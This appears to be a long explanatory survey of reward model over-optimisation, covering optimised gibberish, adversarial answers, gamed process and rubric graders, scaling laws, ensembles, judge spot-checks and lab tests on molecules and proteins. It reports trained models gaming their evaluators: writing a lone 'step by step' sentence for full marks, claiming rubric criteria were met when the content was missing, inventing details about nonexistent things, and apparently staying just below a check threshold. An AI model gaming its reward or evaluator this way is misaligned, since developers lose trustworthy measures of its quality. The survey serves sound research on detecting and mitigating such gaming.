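An exhaustive ranking can also reveal extremes that a reward model misses. To look for them, Christian and colleagues used a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things from Wikipedia. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices. The researchers then had the reward models score the same items, more than 7,000 in all, as answers to a similar question.

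Visitors ranked the universe first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. Visitors ranked electronics 78th, while the models ranked it 3,966th. If the visitors' rankings are the reference, the models missed these extremes. The visitors are an imperfect reference because they volunteered, saw pictures that the models did not, and answered only the question "Which do you rank higher?"

The models' rankings also differed from each other. If there are no ties, the reported correlations imply that two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 65% for a model and the human ranking. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for GRM-Llama3-8B, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, for ArmoRM.

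Reward models disagree partly because they are built on different language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues put 54 versions of the question to the same ten models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words.

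The underlying language models differ in the same way in the probabilities they give these words, even in versions trained only to predict text. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. The text an evaluator scores highest therefore depends partly on what the network learned before it was trained on human preferences.

### Longer answers

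A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows over 16 billion two-token answers, so exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as answers get longer. To search for longer answers that GRM-Gemma2-2B scores highly, Christian and colleagues started from a string and repeatedly swapped tokens, guided by the gradient of the score.

The best single token scored 4.6, while a three-token search reached 9.4 with "LIFE", two asterisks and a full stop. "LIFE" is no better an answer than "love", so most of the gain probably comes from the asterisks, which mark bold type. When the question no longer asked for one word, a longer search reached 9.7 with a friendly but ungrammatical text that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Different starting strings led to different results, so none is certain to be the true optimum. The researchers compare these texts to supernormal stimuli, because the texts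 are still somewhat related to the question and a reader could guess what the model had learned to score highly.

### Optimised gibberish

A stronger search can lose that connection completely. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained a language model by trial and error to raise a reward model's score. Before scoring, they used a fixed substitution to replace each token the language model wrote with another, which turned ordinary sentences into nonsense. This let the search reach texts that a language model would almost never write. The search needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

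They tried two kinds of substitution on two 8-billion-parameter reward models. One is based on Llama and ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The other is based on Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained the search on 10,000 real user requests, then tested it on 100 different questions, with eight answers to each. For comparison, they also scored answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and strings of 2,048 random tokens. "Wins" in the table are answers that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

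| Text | Llama-based: average | Llama-based: wins | Qwen-based: average | Qwen-based: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Under the formula used in training, a lead of 26.3 points (+43.78 against +17.48) implies that people would prefer GPT-5's answer in only about four of every trillion comparisons. The model could not have learned this from any training pair, and its scores here are extrapolated into a range where nothing corrects them.

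The random strings, which serve as a control, are as far from ordinary answers as the optimised gibberish and just as long, yet they score well below GPT-5's answers. The substitution alone doesn't earn a high score either. Before the search began, text passed through the second substitution averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only 9 of 800 answers scored higher than GPT-5's. Text therefore doesn't score highly just because it is out of distribution, and Hein and colleagues found the same with images of digits.

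Testing an evaluator on random nonsense reveals little about the highest score it can give. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^10,460 strings of 2,048 tokens. If only one in a trillion scored above +40, a test of 800 random strings would almost certainly find none, even though more than 10^10,000 would exist for a search to find.

The high scores also depended on length, at least for the first substitution and the Llama-based model. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut the texts short, the shortest pieces had negative average scores. Pieces of 1,792 tokens reached only about +7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30. The researchers conclude that the model responds to these patterns only when enough of the text is present. However, cutting a text short also removes its ending, so the last 256 tokens may matter because of their content rather than the length they add. The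 search scored only complete texts, so it did not select for beginnings that score well on their own.

The evidence that the texts are gibberish is the way they were made and the four examples the paper prints. One example, a response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, repeats programming terms among scraps of several languages. It scored +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story. The paper reports no test with readers and no measurement of how predictable the texts are. The substitution alone doesn't guarantee nonsense, because the search could in principle have learned to write text that the substitution turns back into readable words. The examples make that unlikely, since they are clearly not stories.

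The search also ran without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model. Suppose that model gave each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one half, which is high for such text. It would write the whole text with a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹⁷. A tilt with β = 1 would multiply the text's odds relative to an ordinary answer by only about 3 × 10¹¹, which is far too little to make the text likely. The experiment shows what the evaluator's optimum can look like, but ordinary training with a penalty may never produce such text.

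### False extremes in readable text

A prior gives less protection against bad answers that a language model might plausibly write. To find such answers, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. Four people who did not know where the answers came from then compared some of these answers with ordinary ones. The search succeeds on a question if the target model scores the new answer higher but the human judge prefers the ordinary one.

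| Target reward model | Search by disagreement | Search for a high score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

In the last column, the researchers trained a language model on the target's score for three times the length of training that gave the best results. In a similar test with simulated preferences, such over-trained models often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. A search for a high score that starts from a competent language model does not necessarily end in a false extreme, even when other methods find false extremes easily.

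Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question. The 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. Answers found for one model rarely got high scores from another.

The experiment also illustrates the risk of using a language model as the reference judge. Llama 405B, a much larger language model, confirmed only 24% of the successes against the 70-billion-parameter target, while people confirmed 83%. Part of the gap may come from a stricter rule, which required Llama 405B to prefer the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation. Bukharin and colleagues think Llama 405B may also have misjudged the false extremes, as the target did.

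### Models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such models for mathematics: two from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one from the Qwen family with 7 billion. In the first test, which left out the smallest model, rewording a solution hardly changed the two larger models' scores, but inserting errors changed them inconsistently.

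They then searched for additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The first search added a free vector, which is a list of numbers like those that represent tokens inside the network, but which need not match any real token. This single vector substantially raised the smallest model's scores, but it could not be entered as text. Further searches used up to 100 positions and a penalty that pushed each position towards one real token. The results use real vocabulary but are not natural text, because they consist largely of connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks.

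The next table shows the average score of eight flawed solutions that the search had not used.

| Process reward model | Without additions | With 100 optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the larger Skywork model's resistance to its size, and the Qwen model's to its scoring each solution by its weakest step. But on the eight solutions used for the search, the Qwen model's average score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Since the search ended with a lower score than it started with, it did not find the highest-scoring text, and its failure is only weak evidence that the Qwen model is robust.

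A different search found text that the Qwen model scored far too highly. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to solve the problems, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. Within 100 steps, the score rose to 1.0 while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so even the weakest step of the response gets a high score.

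The same training against the smallest Skywork model produced elaborate but wrong solutions. Their scores passed 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To separate style from content, the researchers had the solutions to a second set of problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so style accounts for about 43% of the gain. The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the problems were very hard for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it had little room for real improvement.

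### Training on the evaluator's own false extremes

Developers can add the false extremes found by a search to the training data. Bukharin and colleagues took about 1,000 of the answers their search found, paired each with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model on these pairs together with the original data. They then repeated the process, and after two rounds their search no longer succeeded.

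This contrasts with the image classifiers of Nguyen and colleagues, which still misclassified evolved images after many rounds of retraining. However, the test of the reward models was easier, because the search stayed within fairly readable text.

Language models trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary ones. Their best quality rose only slightly, at least in the simulated setting, so the main benefit was protection against over-optimisation. The new reward models were at least as accurate on ordinary comparisons, scoring 83.99 on RewardBench, compared with 83.29 for normal training. The procedure took about three times as much computation. Adding many more than 1,000 false extremes made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

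The method assumes that an answer is bad if two reward models disagree strongly about it. In the simulated setting, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the answers found by the search, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. If the second model underrates an unusually good answer, the training would teach the new model to underrate it too. The search also won't find answers that both models overrate.

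A reward model trained to resist one kind of search may also remain vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. They took 100 questions, each with one good answer and three worse ones, and edited the worse answers to try to make them outscore the good one. The edits were simple changes to letters and words, token swaps guided by the model's gradients, or replacements that another language model rated as plausible in context. The table shows how often a worse answer outscored the good one within 512 steps.

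| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Against simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Against several kinds of change | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Training helped most against the kinds of changes it had included, and hardly reduced how often plausible replacements succeeded. It did make all the searches take more steps. With the combined training, plausible replacements needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49, and gradient-guided swaps needed 272 instead of 94, counting each failed search as 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues chose a large number of steps because a short search makes a model look more robust than it is. They had no judge check the edited answers, and a plausible replacement may occasionally have corrected a mistake.

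Combined training also gave somewhat better language models. Language models trained against a robust reward model were compared with ones trained against a normal reward model, under a weaker and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Those trained against the robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6% with the weaker penalty, and won 46.1% and lost 39.9% with the stronger one. Another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judged the comparisons.

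Newer methods let the search and the evaluator improve together. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains one model to turn correct reasoning steps into subtly wrong ones while the process reward model learns to detect them, much as a discriminator learns from a generator's images. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to guide the search for answers it misjudges. Optimised gibberish would be a harder test for such methods because it is much less like ordinary answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues suggest adding this gibberish to the training data, but leave the experiment to future work.

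## Measuring how true quality changes as the score is pushed up

The searches for gibberish show where optimisation can end, but not when it starts to do harm. To find that point, an experimenter has to raise the optimisation pressure in steps and have a reference judge score the results at each step. Telling a win rate of 52% from one of 50% takes about 2,500 comparisons per step, which bring the standard error down to one percentage point.

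*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense of human raters by using a large reward model in their place. Many later experiments copy its design.

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, serves as the judge.
2. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same request, and the judge marks the one it scores higher. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing.
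3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels. They are the evaluators.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning pushes up an evaluator's score, and the judge scores the resulting answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

With both methods, the judge's score first rose and then fell, while the evaluator's score went on rising.

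### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Let R be the judge's average score, counted from the starting model's average in standard deviations. The curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the evaluator and the method.

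For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, as long as no single answer is very likely. If an answer scores higher than a share u of all answers, choosing the best of n multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, the divergence is about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and d is about 2.4.

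The scale d is convenient because, with a perfect evaluator and normally distributed quality, true quality would rise in nearly a straight line as d increases. The best of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24, which is about 1.3 times d in each case. Independent normal errors in the evaluator's scores would make the line less steep but could not bend it downwards. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the evaluator fails on answers unlike its training data.

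The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain falls to zero. The table uses the illustrative values α = 0.48 and β = 0.1, which put the peak at d = 2.4, equivalent to choosing the best of about 860 samples.

| Answers to choose from | Divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.43 |
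| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.52 |
| 28 billion | 23.0 | 4.80 | 0 |

Going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers takes 60 times as much computation and loses a tenth of the gain. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of log n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the judge's scores well when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

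The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.5 (about 20 nats) and falls to zero at d = 12.2 (about 148 nats). The formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation pressure. When Gao and colleagues plotted the judge's score against the evaluator's score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak judge's score.

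### Larger evaluators and more data

Larger evaluators had a smaller β, which moved the peak further out and made it higher. In the best-of-n example, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the distance to the peak and also doubles the gain there, from 0.58 to 1.15. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its true quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

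Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, however large the evaluator was. Above that number, more comparisons helped, but only if they were new. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the judge's score, while going through the same data four times did not.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026, using their 70-billion-parameter judge. For each evaluator, they took the highest true gain over all values of n up to 8,192. This peak followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and a and b are constants.

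Their explanation is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others. If quality is normally distributed, even a perfect choice among 2M answers gains on average at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Replacing log 2M with the divergence gives a second bound, and the smaller of the two bounds is the limit. Pushing the score up further than the data can support therefore brings no more gain in quality and risks over-optimisation.

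Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If the fit still held beyond that range, another improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But for the smallest evaluator, a formula using log M fitted almost as well as one using its square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. By that formula, 150 million comparisons would be enough, so extrapolations from these data are very uncertain.

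### The weakness of a model as the judge

The judge can go wrong, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The evaluator's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge". Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that damages passing vehicles. The judge gave the pothole answer the higher score, 0.55 against 0.48, though most people would surely prefer the sponge.

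Averaging over many questions can cancel isolated mistakes of this kind, but not errors that the judge and the evaluators share. The two are built alike, and the evaluators learn from the judge's labels. If both overrate long answers, the measured curve keeps rising after people start to find the answers worse, so the peak appears too late. If the judge underrates good answers of an unfamiliar kind, the peak appears too early. Gao and colleagues also note that human labels can differ from what people really want, and that their design leaves out this source of over-optimisation.

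Studies using other model judges have found the same general shape. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall with Meta's OPT models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter judge and a 1.3-billion-parameter evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula fitted GPT-4's verdicts with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. The best-of-n formula, which is a quadratic curve in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't show which of the two is better.

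Evidence with people as judges is thinner. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) cite earlier reports of over-optimisation with human feedback but call this evidence anecdotal.

Experimenters can check the outcomes of some tasks without a learned judge. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that choosing from more answers eventually reduced accuracy on some data sets but not on others. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots and measured whether the robot completed its task safely. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those with overestimated scores. Over-optimisation is therefore unlikely to be merely an artefact of learned judges, though it doesn't happen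 on every task.

### Current reward models

Experiments from 2026 confirm that scores rise faster than true quality, but the later decline in true quality is less regular than in the 2022 curves. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families against evaluators from the same two families, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They measured true quality by the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Two language models from Google's unrelated Gemma 4 family agreed with this measure on about 86% of pairs.

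Over 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty, the evaluator's score rose steadily while the judge's score levelled off. In one run the judge's score peaked at step 370 and did not fall significantly afterwards. Across the main runs, the judge's score fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in best-of-n and similar methods as a fall in true quality while score and divergence keep rising. A plateau does not meet that definition, although it makes the score misleading.

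Wang and colleagues measured how misleading the score became by calculating the share of its gain that was not matched by a gain in the judge's score. If the evaluator's score rises by 2 standard deviations and the judge's by 1.2, the share is 40%. By the end of training, it was between 41% and 66%. A a constant correlation of 0.6 between evaluator and judge would also produce a share of 40%. But in the run that peaked at step 370, the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the evaluator must have become less accurate on the answers that training produced.

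A plateau is consistent with the older formula, which is flat near its peak. In the reinforcement learning example above, the gain stays within 3% of its maximum from about 12 to 31 nats, so a run that ended in that range would seem to have levelled off. Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the KL penalty.

The side effects depended on the evaluator. Wang and colleagues asked the language models about 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns. Before reinforcement learning, the models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. After training against the Qwen evaluator, they did so in 97% to 100%. Models trained against the Llama evaluator invented details less often, but they answered fewer ordinary factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. The share of unanswered questions rose from 10% to 67% for the Qwen model and from 21% to 98%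 for the Llama model.

More training data still helped. With best of 64, the unconfirmed share was 42% for evaluators trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

### Rubric graders and reasoning judges

When the evaluator is a rubric, the outcome depends heavily on the grader, the language model that checks the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions with two graders. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, agreed with the panel on 92%. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria that the grader had newly credited. The table gives the share of these that all three panel members rejected.

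| Grader | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a rise and fall like the one seen in 2022. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

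Even the stronger grader could not make up for an incomplete rubric. After the model's medical training with this grader, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when applying the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and a longer answer can contain more. The panel members agree with human experts on single criteria about as well as human experts agree with one another, but this check does not cover the panel's overall preferences.

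Ties at full marks can become common during training. In one run from *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers eventually received full marks on 41.2% of the questions. The answers also increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested explanation was missing.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared evaluators that reason before scoring with evaluators that do not. When models were trained against the non-reasoning evaluators, those evaluators' scores rose while a stronger judge's scores began to fall, as in the older experiments. Models trained against the reasoning evaluators scored well with the stronger judge, though that judge is also a language model.

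### KL penalties

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the evaluator's score but left the judge's score about the same. It could keep the model from going far past the peak in the judge's score, but it did not raise that peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

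A penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can also prevent much of the improvement. Coste and colleagues used evaluators with 44 million parameters and reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single evaluator, only a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation, and that weight noticeably lowered the final quality.

Wang and colleagues tried several weights in one setting. The drop from the peak was 0.067 standard deviations at a weight of 0.001, and at most 0.007 at weights of 0.01 and 0.05. This comparison is weak because each of these weights had only one run, and the drop ranged from 0 to 0.10 among the main runs at a weight of 0.005.

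Stopping training at the right moment would avoid the need for a strong penalty, but the evaluator's score doesn't show when that moment is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They have the language model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers from the question alone. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

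### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble scores each answer with several evaluators. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. To combine the scores, they tried the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus half the variance.

Suppose four evaluators give an answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the mean minus half the variance is 1. Another answer gets 2.5 from all five, so it scores 2.5 by every method. The first answer therefore ranks higher by the mean but lower by the two more cautious methods.

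In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved final quality over a single evaluator by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and by up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong. Quality did not decline with the two cautious methods, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it without a penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to eliminate it, a twentieth of what a single evaluator needed, and it barely reduced quality. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, one network with three separate final layers does about as well as three complete evaluators, and it needs less computation.

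Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members make. If the preferred answers in the training data are usually longer, all five evaluators in an ensemble may learn to reward length. If each then overrates a padded answer by 2 points, the mean and the lowest score are also 2 points too high, and the variance between their scores doesn't reveal the error. Adding evaluators reduces only the error they don't share. If half the variance of each evaluator's error is shared, averaging five evaluators reduces the total error variance to 60% of its original value, and averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 50%. A search for high scores then favours answers that the shared error overrates.

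Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of evaluators worked better than single evaluators, but some forms of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately, from different random starts, worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in the later training on preferences.

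Even evaluators from different developers may be too similar for combining them to help. Wang and colleagues combined a Qwen and a Llama evaluator by taking the lower of the two scores. The language model trained this way beat its starting version in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for a model trained with one evaluator alone. Training with the ensemble also lengthened the answers to 728 tokens, so a shared preference for length may be part of the reason. The comparison covers only two evaluators and two training runs, so it is a warning about one kind of ensemble and does not refute the gains that Coste and colleagues measured.

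### Refreshing the evaluator

A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the evaluator on the kind of answers that the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit from their curve. If a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh evaluator, the final gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the example with α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add 0.2 × 4.5 × log 4, or about 1.2, to a gain of 0.90. This assumes that every new evaluator is as good as the first and that distances add up. The formula also breaks down for very short rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi in which retraining reduced over-optimisation, but by less in each later round.

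Wang and colleagues tested a different way of using the judge in training. They checked a random share of answers by replacing the evaluator's score with the judge's. If the evaluator had overrated one of these answers by more than a set tolerance, they also subtracted a penalty. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, so that the expected penalty stayed the same. In another version, they checked answers that the Qwen evaluator scored much higher than the Llama evaluator did. The Gemma models then compared the final answers with those of the starting model.

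| Checks by the judge | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random, 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Where the evaluators disagreed, 8.2% of answers | 73.1% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones, probably because a few huge fines made the training signal erratic. Targeted checks did not clearly outperform random ones at the same planned rate of 5%, and slight evidence suggested that the language model had learned to stay just below the threshold for a check. The judge was a model that could score thousands of answers cheaply, but checking a fifth of all answers with human judges would be expensive.

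Rubrics can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the criteria to the language model's current answers, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list.

Best-of-n involves no training, so the remedies change how one uses the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that results from ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, but kept improving with a more pessimistic score. In the robot study, choosing at random with a preference for high scores, rather than always taking the top candidate, helped only modestly. No single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error.

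## Tests in which a laboratory measurement is the judge

A trained model used as a judge can make the same mistakes as the evaluator it checks. Chemists and biologists can avoid this problem by making the molecule or protein that the evaluator scores highest and measuring what it does. Neuroscientists can show an optimised image to an animal and record how strongly a brain cell responds. Laboratory tests are expensive, so much of the research on optimised molecules and proteins still uses models or simulations as the judge.

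### Drug molecules and control models

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether a search for new drug molecules finds active ones or only exploits the quirks of one evaluator. They used three sets of 667 to 842 molecules, each labelled as active or inactive against one protein (EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2). The evaluator was a forest of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active. The researchers divided each set into halves and trained three forests:

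- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search tried to raise its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

If the optimised molecules were active, all three forests should have scored them highly. The optimisation score rose throughout the search, but the control scores levelled off at much lower values and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting features peculiar to one forest or to its half of the data. They recommended ending a search when the control scores stop rising.

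Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that the forests might have disagreed before any search began. They set aside a tenth of each set, added close chemical variants of those molecules, and scored them all with the three forests. On the EGFR data, the optimisation model gave its top-rated molecules scores of 0.5 to 0.6, but the data control gave them less than 0.2. Selecting ordinary molecules by one forest's score is therefore enough to produce a large gap between the forests' scores, as regressional Goodhart predicts. The EGFR set had only 40 active molecules, which left about 18 for each half, so it is not surprising that the two forests learned different things.

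Langevin and colleagues then estimated how large a gap to expect during the search. For each optimised molecule, they drew control scores from held-out molecules with a similar optimisation score. The actual control scores did not fall below the interval that contained 95% of these draws. This test is lenient because an average over many molecules can be clearly lower than expected and still lie inside an interval meant for single molecules. The researchers say the search may still have exploited quirks of the model.

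In a second experiment, the researchers made the forests agree before the searches began. For JAK2, they used more trees and required at least three molecules in each final group of a tree. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one molecule from each pair in each half. The same search methods then produced no major gap. But the researchers also started these searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large database, which may explain part of the improvement.

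Agreement between the forests did not mean the molecules were useful. One search method returned structures unsuitable for drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control forests could not detect this problem because they were trained only to predict activity, on the same kind of data as the evaluator. Neither study made the optimised molecules in a laboratory, so their real activity is unknown.

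### Proteins far from the natural sequence

For proteins, a large laboratory test does exist. Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, designed almost 2,000 versions of GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. GB1 is a chain of 56 amino acids. The training data contained binding measurements for nearly every version with one or two mutations, that is, changed amino acids. The researchers compared eight evaluators:

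- A linear model adds up the separate effects of the mutations.
- A fully connected network can also learn how mutations affect one another.
- Three convolutional networks, which differ only in their random starting weights, look for the same patterns all along the chain.
- A graph network does something similar across the protein's three-dimensional structure.
- Two ensembles combine 100 convolutional networks each. One uses the median prediction, and the other uses a cautious value that 95% of the networks exceed.

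For each evaluator, the search looked for high-scoring proteins with exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations. It swapped mutations at random and kept every swap that raised the score. Early on, it also kept some that lowered the score, to avoid getting stuck. For each evaluator and number of mutations, Fahlberg and colleagues ran about 500 searches and selected 41 varied designs, for a total of 1,968.

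They then put the genes for these designs into yeast cells, which carry the resulting proteins on their surface. Proteins that don't fold properly tend to break down before they get there. A fluorescent antibody showed which of the proteins on the surface could bind.

| Evaluator | 5 or 10 mutations | More than 10 mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model and fully connected network | Nearly all bound more strongly than natural GB1 | Most neither bound nor reached the surface |
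| Single convolutional networks and graph network | Some bound, but few with 10 mutations bound more strongly than natural GB1 | Most did not bind, but some reached the surface even with 50 mutations |
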